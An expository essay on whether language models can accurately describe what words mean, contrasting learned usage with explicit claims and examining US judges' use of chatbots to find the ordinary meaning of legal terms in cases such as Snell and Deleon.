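# Can language models say accurately what words mean? Learned usage and explicit claims about language

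## Using words and describing them

A large language model is a program that predicts which word is likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. To predict well, a model must learn from an enormous amount of writing how people use words, and the fluency of today's chatbots leaves little doubt that models do learn this. People also ask chatbots about the words themselves, such as what "landscaping" means, whether a sentence is good English, or whether a skateboard counts as a vehicle. A model's fluency does not show that its answers to such questions are correct, let alone better than a person's.

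The question matters in practice because US judges have asked chatbots what disputed legal terms ordinarily mean, in one case whether putting a trampoline into a family's backyard is "landscaping". The argument for doing this is that a model that has learned from so much ordinary text must give reliable, perhaps superhuman, answers about what words mean. Two computational linguists, Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), object in *Speaking of Language* that learning patterns of usage is different from describing them on request. Philosophers and linguists made the same distinction about people long before there were chatbots.

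### Use, mention and two kinds of claim

In "Jim went to Paris", the speaker uses a name to talk about a man. In "'Jim' has three letters", the speaker mentions the name to talk about the word itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives this pair of examples and a test for telling use from mention, which is whether the sentence stays true when a word is replaced by a phrase with the same meaning. "My brother is a bachelor" stays true when "bachelor" is replaced by "unmarried man", but "'Bachelor' has eight letters" becomes false.

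Quotation marks help readers spot a mention, but speech has none and writers often leave them out. In a dispute over what an insurance policy covers, "Landscaping includes building retaining walls" is a claim about what the word "landscaping" applies to, though it looks like a remark about garden work. Philosophers still disagree about exactly how to distinguish use from mention, but hardly anyone disputes the clear cases.

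Schneider and Anastasopoulos use "metalanguage" broadly to mean language about language, which includes both the statement that "kick the bucket" is an idiom for dying and a request to read something aloud in an Irish accent. A metalinguistic claim is a statement about language, like the one about retaining walls. A metalinguistic prompt is a question about language that someone asks a model, such as "Is this a good sentence of English?" The simplest kind is the direct query, in which a user asks a chatbot what a word means or whether it applies to something.

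Metalinguistic claims come at two levels, which Schneider and Anastasopoulos call instance-level and system-level. A sign that bans vehicles from a park, a stock example in the theory of legal interpretation, raises questions at both. Whether a skateboard is a vehicle here is an instance-level question, like whether a given sentence is grammatical, and the answer may depend on the setting and the rule's apparent purpose. What "vehicle" means is a system-level question. The answer, like a dictionary entry, has to hold for the word as a whole community uses it.

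Skill at using a word does not guarantee skill at describing it, or the reverse. Someone may sort skateboards, wheelchairs and ambulances without hesitation and then give a definition of "vehicle" that includes escalators. A reasonable definition, such as "a thing for carrying people or goods", may still leave it unclear whether a skateboard is a vehicle. So a model that writes good dictionary entries has not shown that it can decide whether a skateboard in the park counts as one.

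### From text to probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The book's example starts with "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. If the program picks "all" and adds it to the text, the model runs again on the longer text and gives "the" .77, "your" .17, "our" .04 and "of" .02.

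To find the probability of a longer continuation, researchers multiply the probabilities the model gives each successive word. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all the" have a probability of .44 × .77, or about .34, while "all your" has a probability of .44 × .17, or about .07. The model therefore rates "all the" between four and five times as likely. The probability of any piece of text, calculated this way, is called its string probability. Researchers can get it directly from the model's outputs without asking the model a question.

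The numbers come from pretraining. The training program feeds the model passages of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the actual words will get a higher probability next time. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. Nobody types in definitions, but a model can better predict the next word in "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by ..." if it treats peonies as flowers. Similarly, a model trained on text that describes hills and decisions as both "hard" and "difficult" can come to treat the two words alike. Linguists call the idea that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings the distributional hypothesis.

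In this way, the model learns implicit usage patterns, which are regularities in how people use a word. These patterns shape the model's predictions, although they aren't written as statements anywhere in the model. For example, its 405 billion numbers contain no sentence like "Peonies are flowers."

People use words in the training text, but they also describe them, in dictionaries, grammar books, court opinions and forum threads about whether to write "in" or "on" before a date. A model learns to predict these descriptions too. When a chatbot defines "vehicle", it may be drawing on how people use the word, on definitions people have already written, or on both, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone. One open research question that Schneider and Anastasopoulos list is how much of a model's performance on such tasks comes from the descriptions.

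Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to consult because it continues the text it is given. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on post-training, says that a base model "does not answer you". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) compares a small base model, which continues the text of an instruction, with a version given further training, which carries the instruction out. A user can still coax answers out of a base model. Jurafsky and Martin point out that if the text reads "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and then "A:", the most likely next word is "Charles", because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers.

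Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions paired with good responses and train it to imitate them. In preference tuning, they show it pairs of its own answers and indicate which answer people preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as doing a sum or writing code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

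Nothing in the standard training stages specifically trains a chatbot to describe its own word patterns correctly, though it may do so anyway. Fine-tuning can change all of a model's parameters, so the chatbot's probabilities are no longer those of the base model that learned from the text. Preference tuning favours the definition that people like, which may not fit the usage. It is also hard to imagine a program that could check whether a skateboard is a vehicle. No one in these stages compares what the model says about itself with what happens inside it, and *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) does not mention the model's internal states in its account of post-training.

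### Following a rule and stating it

People can follow a rule of their language without being able to state it. The classic demonstration is Jean Berko's 1958 study, *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*. Berko showed children aged four to seven a picture of an imaginary bird called a wug, then a picture of two, and had them finish a sentence that needed the plural. 91 percent said "wugs". Berko had made the word up, so the children could not have remembered its plural and must have had some general way of forming plurals. She wrote that such a child knows the rule "albeit unconsciously". This knowledge was limited, since 91 percent could also produce "glasses", but only 36 percent gave "tasses" as the plural of the invented "tass".

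A regular English plural adds an "s" sound after voiceless consonants like the "k" in "book", a "z" sound after most others, and an extra syllable after hissing sounds like the end of "glass". A speaker needs the concepts of noun, plural and voiceless consonant to state this rule, but not to say "wugs". Schneider and Anastasopoulos illustrate the difference with the sentence "5-year-old children can productively form regular plurals of nouns", which is true of five-year-olds although none of them would understand it. Many adults who always get the ending right could not state the rule either.

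Berko asked the children why certain things have the names they have, though she never asked how they made plurals. One child explained that an airplane is "a plain thing that goes in the air". Another said a handkerchief gets its name because you hold it in your hand and go "kerchoo", and a college graduate in her adult group gave the same explanation. These errors are about where a word comes from, not what it applies to, so they show only that a person can use a word correctly for years while holding a false theory of its origin.

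Philosophers call knowledge that guides speech in this way tacit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that speakers can rarely put it into words and mostly cannot bring it to mind. Some doubt that it is knowledge at all, since a cyclist can round a corner without knowing the equations that describe the turn. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. Writing about rules of inference in 1946, he said that knowing a rule shows itself "in performances which conform to the rule, not in theoretical citations of it". His opponents, the intellectualists, reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one intellectualist account, in which a swimmer knows that a certain way of moving is a way to swim, but grasps this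 fact practically and not as an onlooker would. Both views allow that a good swimmer may be unable to explain the stroke.

The psychologist Gary Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, makes the same point about language models. His five-year-old is a highly competent speaker who cannot say what makes a sentence ungrammatical, and he thinks it absurd to conclude from models' poor syntax trees that they haven't learned language. That seems right, but by the same reasoning, a model's skill in using language doesn't show that it describes language accurately. Lupyan also notes that a base model's probabilities can be used to tell whether a sentence is grammatical, even though the model appears unable to judge the sentence when asked. In his preliminary tests, the ability to distinguish grammar from meaning explicitly appeared after fine-tuning on a small set of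 instructions that contained no grammaticality judgments. If that holds up, post-training gives models a way to answer questions about grammar but need not supply the knowledge behind the answers.

The comparison with children breaks down in one respect, because a chatbot has grammar books in its training text and can recite the plural rule when asked. If it has trouble describing language, it will make fluent statements that don't match the facts, rather than say nothing. We then have to decide which facts those statements should match.

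### What a claim about a word can be right about

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that "professor" goes with "she" as readily as with "he". This claim can be checked against at least three things.

One way to test the chatbot's claim about pronouns is to treat it as a report on the model itself and compare the model's string probabilities for sentences with each pronoun. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) uses the term implicit knowledge for whatever an algorithm could extract from those probabilities, in contrast to the explicit knowledge in the model's answers. A match between the claim and the probabilities would not prove that the model had consulted anything inside itself, because two models with similar training will have similar probabilities and give similar answers. Privileged self-access is a stronger achievement, in which a model's reports predict its own states better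 than a near-identical model's answers do.

The claim could instead be about usage in the training text, which researchers could in principle check by counting. Developers seldom publish that text, so researchers count in other large collections and hope that these are similar enough.

Or it could concern how speakers understand the word, including what they would apply it to and what they would take someone to mean by it. Text is evidence of this understanding, but it is not the same thing. Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) stress in *Dancing with Deer* that a model's experience of usage is all text, while a person who hears "below the belt" also stores where they were, who else was there and what was going on. In their exploratory experiments, both models and speakers could work out a new expression from a single example, but only the speakers could reason about two such expressions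 together. Speakers also differ from one another, so there may be more than one answer to how they understand the word.

The three can differ. Jurafsky and Martin use the fragment "The professor said that", with "he" as the next word, to show how a model might learn to associate professors with men. The figures below are invented but plausible.

| Where one looks | "he" | "she" | Is the chatbot's claim right? |
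|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, next word after the fragment | 70 in 100 | 20 in 100 | No |
| Base model's probabilities | .69 | .21 | No |
| Chatbot's probabilities after post-training | .46 | .45 | Yes |
| Speakers, when someone asks whether the sentence misuses "professor" | Fine | Fine | Yes |

The chatbot's claim is right about speakers and about the chatbot's own probabilities, but wrong about the text the model learned from. If the chatbot had said that "professor" goes mostly with "he", it would have described that text correctly but not its own probabilities. It would also have misled anyone who took the remark as a guide to meaning, because the lopsided count reflects which professors people wrote about and does not make "professor" a word for men. What was true of the model also changed between the second row and the third, although English did not.

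Many US judges start from the ordinary meaning of a legal text, which is what its words would convey to an ordinary speaker, either today or when the law was passed. A judge who asks a chatbot directly gets a statement by a post-trained model, which is several steps removed from those speakers. For that statement to reflect, through learned usage, how they understand the words, the training text has to represent them fairly, the model's probabilities have to follow the text, and its answer has to follow those probabilities.

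## The argument from scale and its use in court

The argument from scale reached the US courts in May 2024, in a dispute about a trampoline. Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, could not decide what "landscaping" means, so one of his clerks asked ChatGPT. Newsom published the questions and answers, with his reasons for thinking the answers might be useful, and did the same that September in the case of an armed robber. Both opinions are concurrences, in which a judge who agrees with the result adds non-binding views.

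### A trampoline in the ground

James Snell, a landscaper in Fairhope, Alabama, sank a trampoline into a family's backyard. He dug a pit, laid drains, built retaining walls with a wooden cap, then assembled the trampoline and lowered it in. A few years later a man sued him, alleging that his daughter had fallen off and hit her face on the wood. Snell's policy covered only injuries that arose from "landscaping", a word it did not define, and his insurer refused to defend him because it did not think installing a trampoline counted. The trial judge looked at the dictionary definitions the parties had supplied and sided with the insurer.

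Judge Branch's (2024) opinion for the appeals court in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* did not interpret the word "landscaping". Snell's insurance application had asked whether he built or put up recreational or playground equipment, and he had ticked "No". Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so his answer was enough to decide the case.

Newsom agreed, but by then he had spent "hours and hours (and hours)" on the word. One dictionary's mention of "plant cover" suggested that landscaping has to be natural, but that would exclude walkways and garden lights. If it has to be for looks, that would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done at his own house and had thought of as landscaping. Photographs of Snell's work did not look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why, and he didn't want to decide a case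 on a gut feeling.

The clerk asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It answered that the word refers to altering the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with examples such as planting trees and installing paths, fences and water features. Newsom thought this sensible and close to his own sense of the word. They then asked, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT said yes, it "can be considered a part of landscaping". Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave a similar definition, and its examples included retaining walls, which Snell had built. It was less helpful on the trampoline, answering yes on a broad definition and no on a narrow one, and adding that there was "no right or wrong answer". Newsom concluded from these answers that Snell's job "just might be landscaping".

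He put each question to each chatbot once, which gave him four answers. The two definitions also resemble Wikipedia's, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land", which Snell's brief had already quoted. Bard's opening words are nearly the same, so the chatbots may have been repeating Wikipedia.

Newsom later thought it was a mistake to ask about the trampoline. He wrote that models, like dictionaries, are best used to help show how people use a word in general, and that applying the word to the facts is the judge's job. He would still ask a model the system-level question and no longer ask the instance-level one. But the dispute was over whether installing the trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT's definition is too loose to settle that.

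### Why so much text should help

Newsom's "best reason" for consulting a model is the text it learned from. His kind of legal interpretation starts from how ordinary people talk, and the models train on an enormous record of that talk. He cites a figure of 400 to 500 billion words for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and supposes that they range from novels and doctoral dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. He argues that such a model can predict "how, in the main, ordinary people ordinarily use words and phrases". It should be able to predict the use of "landscaping" because the word appears so often online, including on contractors' websites, do-it-yourself pages and blogs, and in advertisements and government records.

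For comparison, Merriam-Webster's editors work from a database of more than 70 million words. By these figures, the model trained on roughly 6,000 times as much text, but the editors chose their passages for what they reveal about words, and nobody chose the model's training text that way.

Newsom also argues that models take account of context, so they can tell the bat in the attic from the one a baseball player swings, and that they cost little or nothing to use. Judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another, whereas a judge who uses a chatbot can print the exact question and the whole answer, as he did. He considers surveys of the public "wildly impractical" for a working court. He is also wary of corpus linguistics, in which researchers count how a word occurs in a large collection of texts, because critics say the people who assemble the collection have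 too much discretion. That is a strange reason to prefer a chatbot, since he admits he is unsure what its training data contain.

Newsom acknowledges the drawbacks. Chatbots make things up, their answers may not reflect the usage of people who seldom write online, and a lawyer could try one model after another until one gives the answer that suits the client. In a footnote, he reports asking ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan". It described only the sled, though in the South, where his court sits, the word can also mean a knitted cap. He proposes putting more context into the question.

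His verdict was "a pretty firm 'maybe'". LawProse's *Judge Kevin Newsom’s Arresting Candor in a Momentous Opinion* was more enthusiastic. It predicted that history would record the concurrence as the first significant use of AI in judicial decision-making, though it granted that almost all of the concurrence was dictum, meaning remarks that the result does not depend on.

### Thirty answers about restraint

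Joseph Deleon robbed a convenience store by pointing a gun at the cashier. Nothing in the record suggests that he touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robber who has "physically restrained" someone. In *United States v. Deleon*, Judge Rosenbaum (2024) wrote for the court that its precedents required the increase because they apply the phrase to any robber who leaves a victim no choice but to comply. In a separate opinion, she wrote that those precedents were wrong. She looked up "restrained" and "physically" in dictionaries, combined the definitions, and concluded that a restraint has to act on the body, which a pointed gun does not.

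Newsom agreed with her. But he knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase "physically restrained", and a phrase can mean something its parts don't add up to, as "white noise" does. He thought models might be especially useful here because they learn how people use phrases as well as single words. So he asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" Its answer described limiting someone's movement by physical force or with a device such as handcuffs or straps. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave a similar answer. When he asked Claude again, the answer was shorter and left out some of the examples.

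This bothered him. A printed dictionary does not change between readings. He wondered whether the model "wasn't accurately communicating its prediction" about how people use the phrase or, worse, had no accurate prediction to communicate. To find out more, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (Google's replacement for Bard) the same question ten times each, in a new chat each time.

Newsom's concurrence in *Deleon* prints all thirty answers in an appendix. ChatGPT's answers vary in length by a sentence or two, and Claude's vary in how many examples they give. Newsom found "physical force", "physical means" or "physical barriers" in every answer from those two chatbots. Gemini used different wording but gave similar examples, such as holding, tying and locking up. He concluded that the answers shared a "common core", that physical restraint requires tangible force, applied either by bodily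 contact or with some object. Rosenbaum had drawn the same meaning from dictionaries.

But some of the differences go beyond style. Four of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint, and none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's do. This didn't matter in Deleon's case, because he blocked nobody's path, but it might matter for other robbers. Rosenbaum cites one case from another appeals court in which the robbers stood in a victim's way, and a second in which the robber blocked the bank's doors.

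Newsom offers two explanations for the variation. The technical one is a setting called temperature, which controls how readily the program picks a word other than the most probable one. Chatbots normally run with some variation because most users want it. When a clerk set the temperature to zero on a paid version of OpenAI's software, the answer was much like the others, but it ended by contrasting physical measures with "verbal commands or psychological tactics". No answer came closer to the facts of the case, in which the robber relied only on the threat of a gun.

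Miller, in *Extraordinary Meaning*, tried the same thing with Newsom's question about "landscaping". At temperature zero, two answers were nearly identical until their examples, where one had "building terraces" and the other had "arranging outdoor furniture". The furniture example could matter to someone deciding whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping. At the default setting, the answer kept its general sense and added a remark about maintenance. At the maximum, it began normally but became gibberish within two sentences. Miller thinks practical problems make it undesirable for courts to adopt these tools widely at present, but expects judges to use them anyway, so Miller recommends that they set their research plan in advance and collect large batches of answers at a low temperature.

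Newsom's other explanation is that people's answers vary too. He says that if he could ask every American what "physically restrained" means, he would get many slightly different replies with a common core, and that this core is the ordinary meaning. On this view, some variation in a model's answers counts in its favour.

The comparison makes the models look better than it should. All ten of Gemini's answers open with the same sentence, word for word, which would not happen with ten strangers. Asking one model ten times measures its consistency, and a model could be consistently wrong. Agreement among the answers also does not settle Newsom's original worry, because a model that misdescribed its own predictions could do so in the same way every time.

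Judge Newsom's final position in *Deleon* is modest. He denies that AI can bring "scientific certainty" to interpretation, wants judges to keep using dictionaries, and says that models "may well serve a valuable auxiliary role". On this view, a chatbot's answer is one more piece of evidence, and a judge could reject it if all the other evidence contradicted it.

### The scholars' proposal

In both concurrences Newsom draws on *Generative Interpretation* (2024), a *New York University Law Review* article by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who go further than he does. They study contracts by taking well-known disputes, finding the actual agreements, and putting the contested questions to models. One dispute was over whether insurance policies that excluded "flood" damage also excluded damage from the water that came through New Orleans's failed levees after Hurricane Katrina.

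Arbel and Hoffman argue that models can help a court find the ordinary meaning of words in context, estimate how ambiguous a clause is, and fill gaps where the parties left something out. Unlike a dictionary, which lists a word's senses without regard to the contract, a model can take the surrounding clauses into account. They also think using a model is better than relying on judges' possibly biased impressions of a large amount of evidence. A court can ask a model for an answer and a degree of confidence, and can repeat the question to see how often the answer changes. They warn that a model's answers are sensitive to how a question is phrased, and advise users to try several versions and report the range of results.

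They argue that courts could use models to estimate cheaply and accurately what the parties intended. Newsom is looking for ordinary meaning, which can differ from the parties' intent, since two companies may share an understanding of a word that would surprise an ordinary speaker. He also points out in *Deleon* that in studies like theirs, researchers ask a model, at least in part, to apply the words to the facts and decide who wins, while he asks only for a definition. Famous cases are also a weak test, because the training text probably included the courts' opinions, and decades of commentary on some of them, so a model that agrees with the court may be repeating what the court wrote.

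### Later cases

The next judges to quote ChatGPT in a published opinion were considering a question of fact rather than the meaning of a word. Shanker, Howard and Deahl (2025) each wrote an opinion in *Ross v. United States*. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car in Washington for more than an hour on a 98-degree day. The majority overturned her conviction for animal cruelty because the prosecution had not proved that conditions inside the car would make this dog suffer. Deahl, dissenting, thought anyone would know that they would. He asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car in that heat with the windows down a few inches is harmful, and it answered with a firm yes. When he asked about the facts of an older case, in which someone left a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees, it answered that it depends.

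The majority replied in a footnote, citing an earlier case in which the court had refused to let a jury infer from common sense that a working, ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. When asked about such a car, ChatGPT estimated its value at $3,000 to $5,000.

Shanker and colleagues asked ChatGPT no questions about the meaning of a word. A good answer about a hot car or a used one shows that the model knows something about dogs or cars, but not that it can describe how people use a word. Deahl himself warned that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, since it could tell him that the forty-first element in the periodic table is niobium. The warning also applies to words, because a chatbot may know senses of a word that most speakers don't.

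*The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (Sandgrund, 2026) describes a case from March 2026 that did concern meaning. *Chaudhry v. Thorsen* was a defamation suit in a federal court in Illinois over statements suggesting that a teacher was "grooming" a student. The defendants submitted a chatbot's answer to show that "groomer" could have an innocent meaning, such as a man on his wedding day, a servant in a royal household, or someone who looks after animals. The court rejected this argument. It held that the "obvious and only connotation" was of winning the trust of a child or other vulnerable person in order to exploit them, and that the defendants' use of AI was not what Newsom had envisioned. The first two innocent meanings belong to "groom", not "groomer". The third is a real meaning of "groomer", but a list of possible meanings does little to show what the word meant when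 someone said it about a teacher.

Some courts have accepted Newsom's criticism of dictionaries without adopting his suggestion to consult language models. Sandgrund notes a 2025 race discrimination case in New Mexico in which the judge quoted Newsom on the shortcomings of dictionaries, then looked up "gringo" and "guero" on Wikipedia and Urban Dictionary, a website where users write the definitions.

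In a *Yale Law Journal* article of May 2026, Newsom and his chief law clerk, Alana Frederick, refine his view of what judges should look for. They distinguish a text's ordinary meaning, which they call "clean, abstract, and academic", from the way people ordinarily understand it, which depends on the conversation and culture around it. They still think models can help, but now in finding this ordinary understanding. That is harder for a model than giving a dictionary-style definition, because it depends on what people would take a sign or a policy to mean in the circumstances, and people never write much of that down.

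These opinions are good evidence of how lawyers and judges use chatbots, since they record who asked, usually in what words, and what that person did with the reply. They can't show whether the replies about words were right, because nobody in these cases had an independent way to check them. The court in *Snell* never decided what "landscaping" means. In *Deleon*, precedent required a result that the chatbots' definitions, as Newsom read them, would have ruled out. The judge in *Chaudhry* rejected the chatbot's answer based on the judge's own sense of the word, and Newsom found his chatbots reassuring largely because their answers matched his own sense of the words. If they had disagreed, he would have had no way in either case to tell whether he or the chatbot was mistaken.

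### The argument in five premises

Newsom defends the training data at length and says much less about how a model gets from the data to its answer. Spelled out in full, the argument from scale needs five premises:

1. **The training text is a fair sample of ordinary usage.** The people whose writing went into it use words much as the public does, or at least as the people to whom a law or contract applies do.
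2. **Training captures the patterns in that text.** The model's predictions reflect how those people used "landscaping", including the less common uses.
3. **The model can draw on those patterns when someone asks about a word.** What helps it to continue a sentence about landscaping is also available to it when the question is what "landscaping" means.
4. **Its answer reports them.** The definition that a user reads describes the usage the model learned, and is not a definition copied from elsewhere or an answer shaped to please.
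5. **Usage settles meaning.** Once a court knows how people use a word, it knows what the word ordinarily means.

If all five hold, a judge who asks a chatbot what "landscaping" means gets the word's ordinary meaning, drawn from a far larger sample of English than any dictionary editor could read.

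## Whether the argument's steps hold

Some defenders of the argument from scale think it needs little explanation. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who has had Claude draft judicial opinions, compares asking a model about ordinary meaning to asking GPS for directions. He thinks models obviously know how people use words because they "have read the entire Internet, or almost all of it anyway". Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) reply in *Generative Misinterpretation* that someone with enough time could type the same text into a calculator or play it aloud to a tortoise, and neither would become an authority on English. We trust GPS because engineers understand its clocks and radio signals well enough to work out how accurate a reading will be, but nobody can work out the accuracy of a model's answer about "landscaping" in this way.

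The tortoise comparison is a little unfair, since a tortoise learns nothing from English text and a model plainly learns a lot. But the amount of text isn't enough to support the argument, because it also matters whose text it was, what training did with it, and where the model's answer to a question comes from. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025), Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, four linguists and a law professor, argue that judges who trust chatbots on these points believe four "myths": that the training text reflects everyday usage, that developers train chatbots to make correct statements about that usage, that chatbots can generalise accurately from their training text, and that they are less biased than a judge's usual tools.

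### Whose usage the text records

More text reduces the effect of chance on a sample, but it doesn't remove bias. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of the uses of "toboggan" in one Southern region mean a knitted cap, that nobody elsewhere uses the word that way, and that the region supplies 5 percent of the training text's uses of it. The cap meaning will then account for 3 percent of the uses in the training text, and it will still account for 3 percent if the developers collect a hundred times as much text from the same places.

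The law professor Thomas Lee and the linguist Jesse Egbert press this point in *Artificial Meaning?*, which they summarise in *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs* on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They say a collection of texts is representative only if it supports accurate generalisations about how some community of speakers typically uses language, and that this often depends more on the quality of the sample than on its size. OpenAI has said only that it trains ChatGPT on information that is publicly available online, licensed from other companies, or provided by users and human trainers, so outsiders can't tell which speakers the text represents.

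It is also unclear whose usage should count. Mouritsen points out in *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation* that a judge who calls a meaning ordinary implies that it is ordinary for some group at some time, and that judges often leave both unstated. The time can matter a great deal. The first sense of "car" in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, for example, is a wheeled conveyance, usually drawn by a horse. Waldon and colleagues note that a chatbot will answer a judge who asks what a word meant in 1791 even if its developers trained it on nothing from that period.

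Their own objection is that much of the training text isn't ordinary language. Web pages increasingly contain text that earlier models wrote, and developers sometimes add machine-written text on purpose because they are running short of human text. The training text also includes a lot of computer code. Post-training adds instructions and answers that researchers wrote or produced from templates. One early team adapted 62 datasets for this purpose, many of them originally built for tasks such as translation and summarising. Post-training also adds ratings of conversations between a person and a machine, or between two machines. Some research suggests that these ratings lead models to favour words like "delve" and "intricate".

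A defender can reply that these problems matter little for common words. People who write online probably use "landscaping" much as their neighbours do, and post-training may just teach the model to present what it has already learned as an answer. Waldon and colleagues consider this reply and admit that they did not measure how post-training affects answers about meaning. They cite a comparison by the law professor Jonathan Choi, which found that the effect varied with the question and the model family. Dictionary editors, too, rely heavily on published writing. And a model can distinguish between different groups' usage, so it may describe the cap correctly if someone asks what "toboggan" means in the South.

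So the training text is probably a fair enough sample for words that most people use the same way today, and a worse one for regional, spoken or old usage. But a judge may not know which kind of word is at issue. Someone who has only heard the word used for the sled has no reason to ask whether it means something else in the South.

### What training keeps

The critics, including Waldon and colleagues, largely accept that training captures patterns of usage. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that we believe this because the models write fluent text. Developers had trained many earlier programs on human writing and got very bad results, so nobody could have deduced today's fluency from the training method.

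The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024) makes a stronger claim for models, arguing that a language is a public, social thing as well as something in each speaker's head, and that a language model can serve as a scientific model of that public language. If he is right, researchers could learn about English by studying a language model, much as they learn about the weather by studying a simulation of it. But his proposal relies on research into models' inner workings to establish what they represent, and doesn't require a chatbot to describe English correctly when asked.

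The argument is weakest for uncommon uses of a word, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting well on average, and a sense that turns up once in ten thousand uses has little effect on that average. A model's answer about a word can also depend on other parts of the prompt, because the model uses whatever helps it predict the next word. Grimmelmann and colleagues suggest that this includes style. If people who avoid contractions tend to write more conservatively in other ways, a question without contractions may get a more conservative answer. There is currently no easy way to tell whether an answer about "landscaping" rests on how people use the word or on some feature of the question that a court would think irrelevant.

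### Reasoning about words and having the evidence

Waldon and colleagues call chatbots "pseudo-linguists" for two reasons. They claim that models "likely lack the abstract reasoning capabilities needed" to draw original conclusions about language from the many examples in their training text, and that a chatbot asked about a word answers "without actually having analyzed the data". These claims are independent, and only the second has held up.

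Models of late 2026 reason well enough to prove major mathematical theorems, so it would be odd if they couldn't find a pattern in a few hundred sentences. Given 200 sentences that contain "landscaping", a current model can sort them by the kind of work they describe, count each kind, propose a definition and look for sentences that don't fit it. A general inability to reason abstractly is therefore no longer a good explanation of why a model might misdescribe a word.

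But claims about usage, unlike proofs, require observation. A mathematician can derive a theorem from axioms alone, but no axioms imply that Americans do or don't call a sunken trampoline "landscaping", so someone has to look at what Americans say. A chatbot answering from memory can't do this. Training on trillions of tokens changed its parameters, but the text itself stayed with the developers, so the chatbot can't go back to the contractors' websites and count how many mention drains. A person who has read newspapers for forty years is in a similar position. She uses "landscaping" correctly, but she couldn't say what share of the articles that used it were about plants, and getting better at logic wouldn't help her.

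The best reply is that counting isn't necessary. Linguists have long tested claims about language by asking whether a made-up sentence sounds right. A chatbot could write a dozen sentences about work in a backyard, judge which sound natural, and generalise from those. This might let it draw on the usage it has learned without rereading any of it. This could work, but it assumes that the model's judgments follow its learned usage. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found that a model's answers about sentences can disagree with the probabilities it assigns to those sentences.

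A developer can also connect a chatbot to a search engine or a large collection of texts. Lee expects such tools to help with corpus analysis without taking over the judge's job, according to the summary of one of his posts for Reason magazine. That use seems sensible, but the evidence would then be the sentences the model found, which anyone could check, and it would hardly matter whether the model had trained on 400 billion words or 40 billion. Those sentences would be a good reason to trust the answer, but a different one from the argument from scale.

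### Repeating what people say about words

On a forum for English learners, somebody asked whether the noun after "any" should be singular or plural. One contributor answered that it should always be singular, then gave "any of these boys" as another correct example. Waldon and colleagues think this answer is probably in the training text of many models, and offer "I have not eaten any blueberries" as a counterexample. A model learns to put plurals after "any" from the many sentences like this on the web, but it can also learn from the contributor's rule to tell people not to. Training rewards the model for predicting both kinds of text without requiring them to agree.

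Post-training adds more statements about language, and some are wrong. In a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, someone asks a model for words that rhyme with "flung", and it answers "Ring, Wing, King, and Stung", of which only "Stung" rhymes. Nvidia's annotators rated the answer 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 out of 4 for correctness. Nvidia had screened them for English, and at least two people had checked each rating. A dataset from Hugging Face, another AI company, gives "what we have waited" and "what we have accustomed" as paraphrases of "what we have expected".

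These examples show that a rater's or a researcher's own judgments about language go into training, but not that the judgments do much damage. Waldon and colleagues took the examples from just two public datasets and say that their search was limited. A 2 for correctness is also a mediocre score, so a model trained to aim for high scores might learn to avoid such answers. The leading companies keep their data secret, so outsiders can't check whether it is better. Lawfare points out a further worry, that these companies have the technical means and the commercial motive to change their models' outputs deliberately.

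The strongest reply to the charge of copying is that most of what people write about words is better than the forum's rule about "any". A chatbot that repeats a good dictionary gives its user a good definition. But that definition is reliable because an editor studied the word, not because the chatbot was trained on gossip magazines and comment threads. A judge who found that a chatbot agreed with the dictionary might think that two sources supported a reading when only one did. Tracing the answer back to the training text could sometimes reveal that it was copied.

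Copying can't explain all of a chatbot's answers about what words mean. No dictionary covers whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, for example, so a chatbot has to produce a new answer when someone asks. It may generalise from how people use the word, apply a definition it has seen, or produce the "yes, it can be" that people often give to questions of this form.

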